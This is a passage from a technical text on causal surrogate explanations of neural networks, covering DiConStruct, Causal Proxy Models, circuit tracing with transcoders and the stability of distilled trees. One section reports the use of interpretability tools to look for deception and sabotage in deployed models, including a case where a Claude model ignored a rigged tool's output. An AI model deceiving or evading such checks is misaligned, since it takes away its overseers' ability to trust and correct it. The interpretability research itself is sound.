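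$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_c P(y \mid c, x)\,P(c)$$

The formula compares applicants with the same background, then weights each comparison by how common that background is. Counterfactual questions generally require the full equations, which lenders do not have. Galhotra and colleagues therefore work out when records and a causal graph are enough to estimate or bound the answer. For one approved applicant, their system gives credit history a "necessity score" of 53%, the chance that the lender would have refused the loan if the credit history had been worse.

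### How DiConStruct works

Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) built *DiConStruct*, a surrogate in the form of a structural causal model, at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. The same group's earlier system, *ConceptDistil* (Sousa, Moreira and colleagues, 2022), imitated a classifier and predicted concepts at the same time, but had no causal graph.

The engineer first chooses concepts, such as "suspicious device" and "good customer history", and obtains training cases that say which concepts are present. The engineer must also provide a causal graph that connects the concepts to each other and to the target network's score. DiConStruct then processes each case in two stages. A neural network reads the case and produces a background value $u_k$ for each concept. A structural causal model combines these values, starting with concepts that have no parents:

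$$\hat{c}_k = \sigma\Bigl(b_k + \sigma^{-1}(u_k) + \sum_{j \in \mathrm{PA}_k} w_{jk}\,\sigma^{-1}(\hat{c}_j)\Bigr)$$

Here $\hat{c}_k$ is the predicted probability that concept $k$ is present, $b_k$ is a constant and $w_{jk}$ is the strength of the arrow from concept $j$. The function $\sigma^{-1}$ turns a probability into a logit, and $\sigma$ turns it back. A similar equation, without a constant, gives the surrogate's estimate of the network's score. In the global variant, each arrow has the same strength in all cases. In the local variant, another neural network sets the strengths for each case. People can read the concepts and arrows, but not the networks that produce them.

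Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = L_D + \beta L_C + \gamma L_E$$

The distillation loss $L_D$ measures how far the surrogate's score is from the target network's. The concept loss $L_C$ compares the predicted concepts with their labels. The independence loss $L_E$ penalises background values that depend on one another, since such dependence would suggest a common cause missing from the graph. A small network estimates this loss by learning to distinguish real sets of background values from sets shuffled across cases.

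DiConStruct finds a concept's attribution by setting the concept to present or absent, recalculating the score and subtracting the original score. In one fraud case, "suspicious device" contributed most to the prediction of fraud.

Moreira and colleagues tested the method on two networks, one that recognises warblers in bird photographs and one that detects fraud. The fraud tests used 107,000 of the transactions for which the fraud system's output was least certain. Fidelity in the table is 100% minus the average absolute difference between the two scores. A concept bottleneck predicts concepts first, then calculates its output from them alone.

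| Surrogate | Birds | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DiConStruct, global | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| DiConStruct, local | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Concept bottleneck | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Ordinary neural network without concepts | 96.3% | 97.9% |

The bird figures are less impressive than they look because only 12.6% of the photographs show warblers. If the network's scores average about 0.126, a surrogate that always output zero would have a fidelity of 87%. DiConStruct also predicted the bird concepts correctly only about 75% of the time, and the fraud concepts about 82%.

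### Where the causal graph comes from

DiConStruct takes its graph as an input, which experts can supply or an algorithm can infer from data. Moreira and colleagues used three such algorithms and compared their graphs with a trivial graph that has no arrows between concepts. On the bird data, the global variant had a fidelity of 93.9%, 94.3% and 92.8% with the inferred graphs and 93.8% with the trivial one. On the fraud data, the inferred graphs gave between 96.1% and 96.6%, and the trivial graph gave 96.4%. Fidelity therefore cannot show which graph is right, or even whether the arrows are needed.

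*CIDER-FM* (2026) uses two causal models to show why observed data may not reveal the direction of causation. In the first, $Z$ causes $T$ and $T$ causes $Y$. In the second, $Y$ causes $T$ and $T$ causes $Z$. In both models, all three variables average zero, the correlation between $Z$ and $T$ is 0.65, and the correlation between $T$ and $Y$ is 0.9. No amount of observed data can distinguish the models. But setting $T$ to 2 changes the average of $Y$ to 1.8 in the first model and leaves it at zero in the second. An experiment on $Z$ would also distinguish them, because it would change $T$ only in the first model.

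The graph also mixes the two kinds of cause seen in the pneumonia case. Arrows between concepts represent causes in the world that produced the data, while arrows into the score represent causes within the network. Moreira and colleagues point out that no hidden factor can interfere, because the network's input is the only possible cause of its output. This is true of the whole input, but the concepts only summarise it. An arrow from wing colour to the warbler score might appear only because birds with that colouring often sit among leaves that the network has learned to recognise. The method assumes that the concepts are complete enough to rule this out, which Moreira and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

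### The network's score as an input

The local variant can use the network's own score to set the strengths of its arrows. Moreira and colleagues included the score to raise fidelity and credit it for the local variant's advantage. That advantage should make an engineer suspicious, because the local variant matched the target better than an ordinary neural network that did not have to use concepts.

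A surrogate that receives the network's output can copy it. Suppose the network's score is 0.9, with a logit of 2.20, and the surrogate has one concept with a predicted probability of 0.8 and a logit of 1.39. An arrow strength of 2.20/1.39, or about 1.58, makes the surrogate's score exactly 0.9. Almost any concept can be given a strength that produces this match, even a concept that the network ignores.

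The copied score would also produce a false attribution. If we set the concept's probability to 0.2, its logit becomes −1.39. The arrow strength stays the same because it still depends on the original score, and the surrogate's score falls to 0.1. The explanation would then attribute a change of 0.8 to the concept when its real effect on the network is zero. The published results do not show whether any trained surrogate behaved this way. An engineer can avoid the risk by leaving the score out of the surrogate's inputs, or by reporting the global variant's fidelity.

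### Direct effects under the name of total effects

Moreira and colleagues call their attributions "total concept effects", but their prediction step holds all other concepts fixed. If one concept influences another, the attribution leaves out the part of its effect that passes through the other concept. In their fraud example, the absence of a good customer history makes other signs of fraud more likely. Because the prediction step holds those signs fixed, the attribution for customer history covers only its direct effect on the score.

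In the braking example, the same procedure would give an effect of zero for slowing from 10 to 6 metres per second, because it would leave the gap at 10 metres. This is correct for the direct effect but wrong for the total effect. With the trivial graph, the two effects are equal because no concept influences another.

None of the published measures would reveal these errors. Moreira and colleagues report the target network's accuracy, fidelity, concept accuracy and how much the attributions vary between cases. A direct test would edit a concept in the input, such as a bird's wing colour, and compare the change in the network's score with the attribution.

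### Causal Proxy Models and restaurant reviews

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) trains a surrogate on edited inputs and tests it in this more direct way. It uses the *CEBaB* benchmark (2022), which began with 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers edited each review to change its description of the food, service, noise or ambiance, while trying to leave the rest alone. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. The networks to be explained predict a review's rating from one to five stars.

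If $x$ is a review, $\tilde{x}$ is its edited version and $h$ is the network, the effect of the edit is $h(\tilde{x}) - h(x)$. The surrogate $g$, called a proxy, learns from two losses:

$$L_{\text{mimic}} = \mathrm{CE}\bigl(h(x),\, g(x)\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{counterfactual}} = \mathrm{CE}\bigl(h(\tilde{x}),\, g(x; t)\bigr)$$

CE is cross-entropy, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The mimic loss trains the proxy to match the network's output on the original review. The counterfactual loss gives the proxy the original review and a marker $t$ that means, for instance, "make the food negative", and trains it to match the network's output on a version that a person edited in that way. After training, the proxy needs only the original review and the marker to estimate the effect of a change. Another variant conveys the change by altering one of the proxy's internal values.

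Wu and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and actual effects on the five possible star ratings. For BERT, a language model adapted to rate reviews, the best earlier method had an average error of 0.74. The proxy's error was 0.45 when it learned from human edits, and 0.63 when the training pairs were different reviews with the desired concepts. An error of 0.45 is still substantial because, if the outputs are probabilities, it is equivalent to putting 0.32 of the probability on the wrong star rating.

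The comparison with earlier methods is uneven because those methods had not trained on the edited reviews. Wu and colleagues also tested S-Learner, which predicts the four concepts and then uses logistic regression to predict the network's output from them. Its error for BERT was 0.74 without the edited reviews and 0.73 with them. The improvement therefore seems to come more from training on matched pairs than from having more texts.

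S-Learner's final formula is short enough to read, but each proxy is as large as its target network because it starts with the same architecture and weights, including 12 layers for BERT. The proxy can estimate how the target's output would change if a review described worse food, but its steps are no easier to read than the target's. An engineer could use it to check the effects that a smaller surrogate predicts, though editing the review and running the target network would be more reliable.

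### What followed

Language models soon made such edits easy to produce. Wu and colleagues had already prompted GPT-3 to edit reviews, then run the target network on the results. For a classifier based on GPT-2, this gave an error of 0.43, close to the 0.41 of the proxy that used internal values. Gat, Calderon and colleagues developed the approach further in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023). They regard having to train a new proxy for every network as a major disadvantage, whereas the same edited texts can test any number of networks.

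They instruct the language model to change one concept while holding confounders fixed. Confounders are variables that affect both the concept and the outcome, and would otherwise distort the comparison. To measure a direct effect, they also hold fixed the concepts through which the change would act. They also offer an alternative, up to 1,000 times faster, that finds an existing text that differs in the chosen concept but is otherwise similar.

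Gat and colleagues propose a minimum standard called order-faithfulness. If an explanation ranks food above noise, changing the food must have a larger effect on the network's output than changing the noise. Scores of 5 and 1 would pass if the real effects were 0.5 and 0.1, since only the order counts. They prove that a method based on good approximate counterfactuals meets this standard on average. A method that uses only observed data can fail, because a hidden confounder can reverse the true order without changing the data.

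*MCCE* (2024) addresses the problem of concepts missing from the data and uses the input-based proxy as one of its baselines. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weaknesses of CEBaB, whose reviews are short and whose four concepts have only simple relationships. Human edits also only approximate real counterfactuals, because an editor may accidentally change something else.

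LIBERTy generates artificial texts from a known structural causal model. Its equations set the value of each concept, and a language model writes a text from those values, using a template and an invented author. To create a counterfactual, LIBERTy changes one concept, recalculates the concepts that depend on it and has the language model write the text again with the same template and author.

The three datasets cover disease detection, job applicant screening and workplace violence prediction. Methods that match similar texts performed best overall, though Toker and colleagues found much room for improvement. They also compared the effect of race they had written into the data with how networks responded when an applicant's race was changed. Networks trained on the data could reproduce that effect, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. GPT-4o barely responded to demographic changes,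 possibly because of its later training.

### Eleven language models compared

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta also broke down the results of their comparison of language models by the correct answer. The table gives the median $r^2$ across pairs of models for their preferences (the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no") and for the effects of deleting one sentence.

| Questions | Preferences | Effects of deletions |
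|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is yes, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is no, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap nearly disappears when the correct answer is held fixed. Across all questions, the models' preferences fall into two groups, one for each answer. Two models can have a high $r^2$ just by putting the same questions in the same group, even if they differ on which answers are more certain. Deletion effects lack this advantage because they measure changes from each model's own starting point.

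When both models are right, their deletion effects match better than their preferences. Selecting these questions removes all the cases where the models prefer different answers, which narrows the range of preferences and tends to lower the $r^2$ for preferences. The result therefore does not mean that correct models generally have the same reasons. Chlenski and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic to report alongside the overall figures.

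Deleting single words instead of sentences reduced the match between effects to 0.168, while the match between preferences stayed at 0.719. A surrogate that correctly predicts the effect of removing a sentence may therefore be wrong about which word in it mattered.

A moderate average can hide cases where one model explains another well. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, a model with public weights, to predict which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In a third of cases, a single sentence gave the strongest support for the answer. Qwen chose the right sentence in 82% of these, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for chance. In the other cases, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Its confidence did not help to identify the cases where it predicted well.

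These models are not distilled surrogates, but the same breakdown is useful for any surrogate. An engineer should check whether the surrogate predicts the effects of changes within each decision, as well as which decision the network makes.

### An intervention test

An engineer can test a surrogate's causal claims about a network as follows:

1. **Turn the explanation into a prediction.** "It braked because the gap was short" becomes "it would not have braked with a longer gap". State whether the effect is direct or total. A claim about the outside world needs an experiment or a well-supported causal graph as well.
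2. **Draw new cases** from the situations in which people will use the explanation. Set aside and report those where the two models disagree before any change.
3. **Choose the changes.** Include features that the explanation leaves out, since leaving them out implies that they don't matter. Reject impossible inputs, and check that edits to text or images change only the intended concept.
4. **Run both models on the same changed inputs.** For a direct effect, hold the other variables fixed. For a total effect, use a causal model to recalculate the variables that depend on the change.
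5. **Compare the changes in output,** including their direction and size. Many interventions have no effect, so a surrogate that never responds can score well. Count separately the cases where the network's decision changes and those where only the surrogate's does.
6. **Report the results by feature, original decision and region.** The earlier sample-size calculation applies separately to each kind of case and change.
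7. **Withdraw any claim that fails,** or refit the surrogate with changed inputs and test it on new cases.

The invented braking network shows how the results can differ from ordinary fidelity. The network and the three surrogates below all brake in three of the eight states from the earlier table: 8 metres at 5 metres per second, 10 metres at 10 metres per second, and 15 metres at 10 metres per second. Cutting the speed by 60% or multiplying the distance by 2.5 makes the time gap 2.5 times as long, and either change makes the network release the brake in all three states.

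| Surrogate | Matches on the eight original states | Correct after the speed cut | Correct after the gap increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One split, at a gap of 20 metres | 6 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Six leaves, using gap and speed | 8 of 8 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| One split, at a time gap of 2 seconds | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The tree with one split on gap correctly shows that a longer gap would release the brake, but it wrongly omits speed. The six-leaf tree matches all eight original outputs but fails in one case. When the gap is 8 metres and the speed is 2 metres per second, it predicts braking because the gap is below 10 metres, although the car is four seconds from the vehicle ahead.

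## Surrogates for the inside of a network

Suppose two engineers each build the invented braking network. One version doubles the closing speed to get the distance the car needs, and brakes when the gap is shorter than that. The other divides the closing speed by the gap and brakes when the result is above 0.5. Both give the same output for every input, so no surrogate fitted to inputs and outputs can distinguish them. An engineer has to change a value inside the network to find out which version is in the car.

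Large language models can also reach the same answer by different routes. A model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas may have derived "Texas" first, or it may have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin. To tell these routes apart, researchers train interpretable surrogates for the network's internal parts, which imitate its internal values as well as its final answer.

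### Transcoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. A typical layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons, transforms the information at each token. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that later layers take as input.

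Many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so a list of active neurons explains little. A common theory is that the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this with transcoders. A transcoder is a distilled surrogate for one MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and learns to predict its output, using a larger set of units called features, only a few of which are active at once. The related sparse autoencoder only reconstructs the network's state at one point, so it does not imitate the computation between states.

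### Circuit tracing step by step

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on transcoders to explain single outputs. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial one. Their stand-in is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

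$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. The matrices $W$ are learned, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and real MLP outputs, plus a penalty for active features.

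To explain one output, the researchers then:

1. Replace the output of every MLP with the transcoder's prediction.
2. Freeze what the transcoder does not model. Attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, keep the values they had when the original model read the prompt. So do the divisors that rescale the residual stream.
3. Add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the real MLP output minus the predicted one. The stand-in now reproduces the original's output on this prompt exactly.
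4. Draw a graph of contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs.
5. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
6. Change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Freezing makes the contributions easy to calculate. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a fixed weight, $A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a "Texas" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.5, a "capital" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.4, and an error term that contributes 0.7. The total is 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 3. Half of it comes from "Texas", and 23% comes from the error term, which is the part the transcoder failed to capture.

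Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use the Dallas question to show why the last step is needed. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained a "Texas" feature on the way to "Austin", but it was only a hypothesis that the original model used this feature. Anthropic's researchers then replaced the "Texas" feature with a "California" one in the original model, and it answered "Sacramento". We would not expect that answer if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

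Other interventions gave less clear results. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the rough size but taken the last digit from 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should then give 92, with the last digit taken from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

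Some of the agreement in these tests is automatic, because freezing attention makes the direct effect of one feature on another almost certain to match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard only the indirect effects as a real test. They also often had to push a feature well below zero to change the output, and they usually reported the range of layers where the intervention had the greatest effect. Their interventions thus support the broad outline of a graph better than its individual edges.

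### How often the stand-in matches the original

Without error terms or freezing, the largest stand-in for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement would probably be higher on easier text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the prompts, models and transcoders all differ.

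The error terms make the match exact by construction, so it is no better evidence of the right mechanism than the convolution kernel's exact fit. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compared how the stand-in and the original respond to changes. One layer after a change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew over later layers. The graphs did better at ranking influences. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature was 0.72.

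### What the graph leaves out

An error term contributes to later nodes but has no incoming edges, so a reader can't trace where it came from. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels from the prompt through features instead of starting at error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.617 for the best of four designs, which leaves 38% of the influence unexplained. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports about 0.8 on the small models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

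The unexplained part can be much larger on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, scrambling the capitalization and spelling of the request, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

Freezing attention hides other steps in the model's computation. In one multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature marking text that follows "(b)", but not to anything that explained why 1945 was correct. That step depended on where the model directed its attention, which the method holds fixed.

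Cross-layer features can also make a computation look shorter than it is. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph reduced them to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. If the original model works that way too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

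### Size and readability

These surrogates are often larger than what they replace. One MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, has 10,240 neurons, and a commonly used transcoder for it has about 262,000 features, some 25 times as many. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Training them also takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on a high-end graphics chip for a model with 9 billion parameters.

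Readability therefore depends on how few features are active and how well people can name them. On average, 235 of the 30 million Haiku features were active at each token. Researchers label a feature by examining the texts that activate it most strongly, and they group features that seem to play the same role. Šekrst and Geld point out that training rewards accurate reconstruction from a few active features, whether or not anyone can interpret them.

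The labels can be wrong or too broad. Even in arithmetic, where they could check every case, Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They also found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no feature was active on all twelve, so a single box labelled "say 'during'" would hide the differences between them.

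Pruning involves a similar compromise. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph. For one short prompt, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting), and 0.58 with 27 nodes. A reader who sees only the smallest graph should also see its score.

### Evidence on faithfulness from 2026

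A transcoder can predict a layer's output well without using the layer's own mechanism. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this on 13 published transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They found that many features were close copies of single neurons, the units transcoders were supposed to improve on. In the later layers of most models, these copies accounted for about half or more of all feature activity.

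They then compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in input. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron copies alone scored just as high, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. The other features were also less reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each, differing only in their random starting weights, just 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other.

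They also built a simpler stand-in for the MLP that keeps only the most active neurons and applies a small trained correction to their combined output. It reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than the transcoders did but kept the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves reconstruction but has little effect on the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoders, but they had not used this correction.

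Features responded to specific two-word phrases far more reliably than neurons did, and graphs built from some of the transcoders had higher replacement scores than those built from neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski mostly studied separate transcoders for each layer, so their evidence that cross-layer links are unfaithful is preliminary. It comes from two small models, in which features that relied more on cross-layer links looked less like any neuron.

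Researchers can measure errors directly when they know a network's true internal features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses such a network and compares each method's output directions with the true ones. Transcoders reached an average cosine similarity of 0.709 and sparse autoencoders 0.465, so transcoders were clearly better but far from exact. As a possible remedy, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes training the transcoder to match both the layer's outputs and its responses to small changes.

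### Interchange interventions

Circuit tracing starts with features and looks for a mechanism. Researchers can also start with a proposed mechanism, written as a simple causal model, and look for it in the network. To do this, they use an interchange intervention. They run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, then rerun the base with one internal value replaced by its value from the source run. They make the corresponding swap in the causal model and compare the outputs.

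Swapping an internal value can distinguish the two versions of the braking network, even though they give the same output for every input. Suppose the base input is a gap of 35 metres at 20 metres per second, and the source input is a gap of 15 metres at 10 metres per second. Both versions brake on both inputs. The proposed causal model has one internal variable, the distance needed to brake, which is 40 metres for the base and 20 for the source. If we put the source value of 20 into the base run, the model predicts no braking because the 35-metre gap is now long enough. The version that calculates distance also doesn't brake. The other version stores speed divided by gap, so the swap changes its stored value from 0.57 to 0.67, and it still brakes.

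If such swaps always have the same effect in both, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how close they come:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\left[\,h_{Z\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\,\right]$$

Here $h_{Z\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output for base $b$ when its internal part $Z$ takes the value it had for source $s$. $A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the causal model's output after the corresponding swap of variable $V$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. Causal Proxy Models train a new network to respond to such changes, whereas researchers using this method look for the correspondence in an existing network.

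In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were early to apply this to a general-purpose language model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. They asked Alpaca whether a price fell within a stated range, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. Because a variable may be spread over many neurons, they trained a rotation (a linear map) of the network's internal values to collect the variable in a few coordinates they could swap. They tested four causal models, each of which solves the task perfectly.

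| Variable in the causal model | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range as a whole | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The results favour the explanation that the network checks the price against each limit separately. The mapping still worked when Wu and colleagues changed the price range, added irrelevant text or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". As a control, they ran the search on an untrained network with random weights. IIA there reached up to 69%, about what always guessing the same answer would achieve, and fell to 0% under the same changes.

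### Matches in random networks

The control might have come out differently if the mapping had been more flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. One assumption is that the network's internal values preserve all the information in the input. A flexible enough mapping can then perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

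They tested this on language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the causal model's variable recorded the order of the names. With a small reversible neural network as the mapping, they reached 100% IIA on models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after the model had been trained.

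The proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. It also does not invalidate the Alpaca result, since Wu and colleagues used a linear mapping. But that result now depends on the assumption that networks store such variables in a linear form, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Reports of an IIA score therefore need to describe the mapping and give the score that the same mapping achieves on a random network.

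### Use in safety assessments

Developers already use these methods on deployed models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs, which circuit tracing produces, among the tools in its alignment assessment, which looked for behaviour such as deception and sabotage. The card describes this use as experimental, and most of the assessment relied on other evidence, including automated tests of behaviour and reports from pilot users and outside testers.

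Šekrst and Geld describe a case in which a Claude model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its own earlier answer. A method that translates internal activations into English suggested that the model was reusing a stored answer, and attribution graphs confirmed this. The confirmation is useful because the translation method can produce false details.

Anthropic used sparse autoencoders on Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, lists features with labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Investigators can use an active feature of this kind to find a suspicious episode, but only an intervention can show whether the feature affected what the model did.

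Using these tools to show that a model is safe is much harder. A graph covers one output, takes considerable human effort to interpret, and may consist mostly of error terms on the prompts that matter most. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists false confidence from partial understanding as a risk and the fidelity of stand-ins as an open problem. An assessor can reasonably use a graph to investigate a known incident, but should not treat the absence of a worrying feature as evidence that the model has no dangerous behaviour.

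## Checking that the explanation is stable and not one of many

An engineer who fits a surrogate twice can get two different explanations of the same output, even though the network has not changed. For the invented braking network, a tree that splits once on the gap matches six of the eight states in the earlier table whether its threshold is 11, 20 or 40 metres. All three trees brake at a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, as the network does, but the explanation is a gap under 11 metres in the first tree, under 20 in the second and under 40 in the third. At that speed the network releases the brake at 20 metres, so someone relying on the 11-metre tree would expect the release far too early, and someone relying on the 40-metre tree far too late.

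We cannot use fidelity to choose between the three trees because it is equal for all of them and does not reflect where the mismatches occur. The network's threshold is 10 metres at a closing speed of 5 m/s, 20 metres at 10 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s, so each tree is roughly right at one speed and wrong at others. If we test only the three states at 10 m/s, the 20-metre tree matches all three and the other two trees match two each.

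The usual program for growing trees picks the split with the lowest Gini index, which is the chance that two random draws from the same side of the split get different decisions, averaged over both sides. The index is 0.333 for thresholds of 11 and 40 metres and 0.375 for 20 metres, so the program rules out 20 metres and has to break a tie between the other two. Adding a single state can break the tie either way. If the engineer happens to add a state with a gap of 25 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the 11-metre split has the lower index, at 0.317 against 0.381. If the closing speed in the added state is 20 metres per second, the 40-metre split has the lower index by the same margin.

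### How many queries a reproducible tree needs

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how much refitting changes larger trees. One of their target models was a random forest that diagnoses severe depression from an 88-question survey. They kept the forest fixed and fitted a six-layer tree to it 100 times, drawing new inputs each time, and got 100 different trees. Trees are especially unstable because a different split near the top changes the data that reaches every split below it.

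Their remedy relies on being able to query the model as often as necessary. At each node of the tree, their method does the following:

1. It draws inputs that reach the node, runs them through the model and calculates the Gini index of every candidate split.
2. It compares the best split with each rival and estimates the probability that a new sample of the same size would put the rival ahead.
3. It adds up these probabilities, which gives an upper limit on the chance of choosing any other split.
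4. If the total is above a tolerance, which was 10% in their experiments, it draws more inputs and tries again. If it reaches a cap on the number of inputs, it accepts the best split so far.

The number of inputs to try next comes from the normal distribution:

$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the current number of inputs, $p$ is the current probability of choosing differently and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than $z_p$ standard deviations with probability $p$. If 1,000 inputs leave a 20% chance of a different split, $z_p$ is 0.84. For a tolerance of 10%, $z_\alpha$ is 1.28, so the method needs about 2,300 inputs.

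The table shows the results of 100 refits on five of their datasets. Two trees count as the same only if they use the same features and thresholds.

| Data | Different trees, fixed sample | Different trees, with the test | Refits that gave the commonest tree, with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression survey | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
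| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

The fixed sample was nine times the size of the training data, while the test could use up to 500,000 inputs for each split. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker expect the ordinary method to do about as well if given as many inputs at every node. The improvement therefore comes from the extra queries, and the test shows where they are needed. On artificial data with just five features, the tree became fully reproducible only when they allowed a million inputs per node.

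Fidelity scores did not reveal this instability. Both kinds of tree agreed with the forest in over 80% of cases at almost any decision threshold, with no significant difference between them. The journal version of *Approximation Trees* (2024) also reports that changing the cap on queries left fidelity unchanged. It repeats the experiment on a neural network with five hidden units, trained on breast-cancer data. Extra queries again made the trees more reproducible, although the fixed-sample trees were already slightly more stable than they had been for a forest, probably because the network's outputs were mostly close to 0 or 1. The network was very small and its task was easy, so larger networks may need more queries.

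Requiring the whole tree to recur across refits is stricter than necessary for explaining one output. A full six-layer tree has 31 splits. If each split recurs in 95% of refits, independently of the others, the whole tree recurs in about 20%. But the path to one leaf has at most five splits, so it recurs in at least 77%.

### Rule lists, formulas and attributions

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extended the idea to surrogates that do not grow one split at a time. Their method generates many candidate surrogates, groups them by structure and picks the best in each group. It then estimates how many inputs it needs for a new sample to choose the same group. To separate two candidates, it needs

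$$n > \frac{2 z_\alpha^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference between their average errors and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that difference from one input to the next. The factor of 2 allows for chance variation in both the current sample and the new one.

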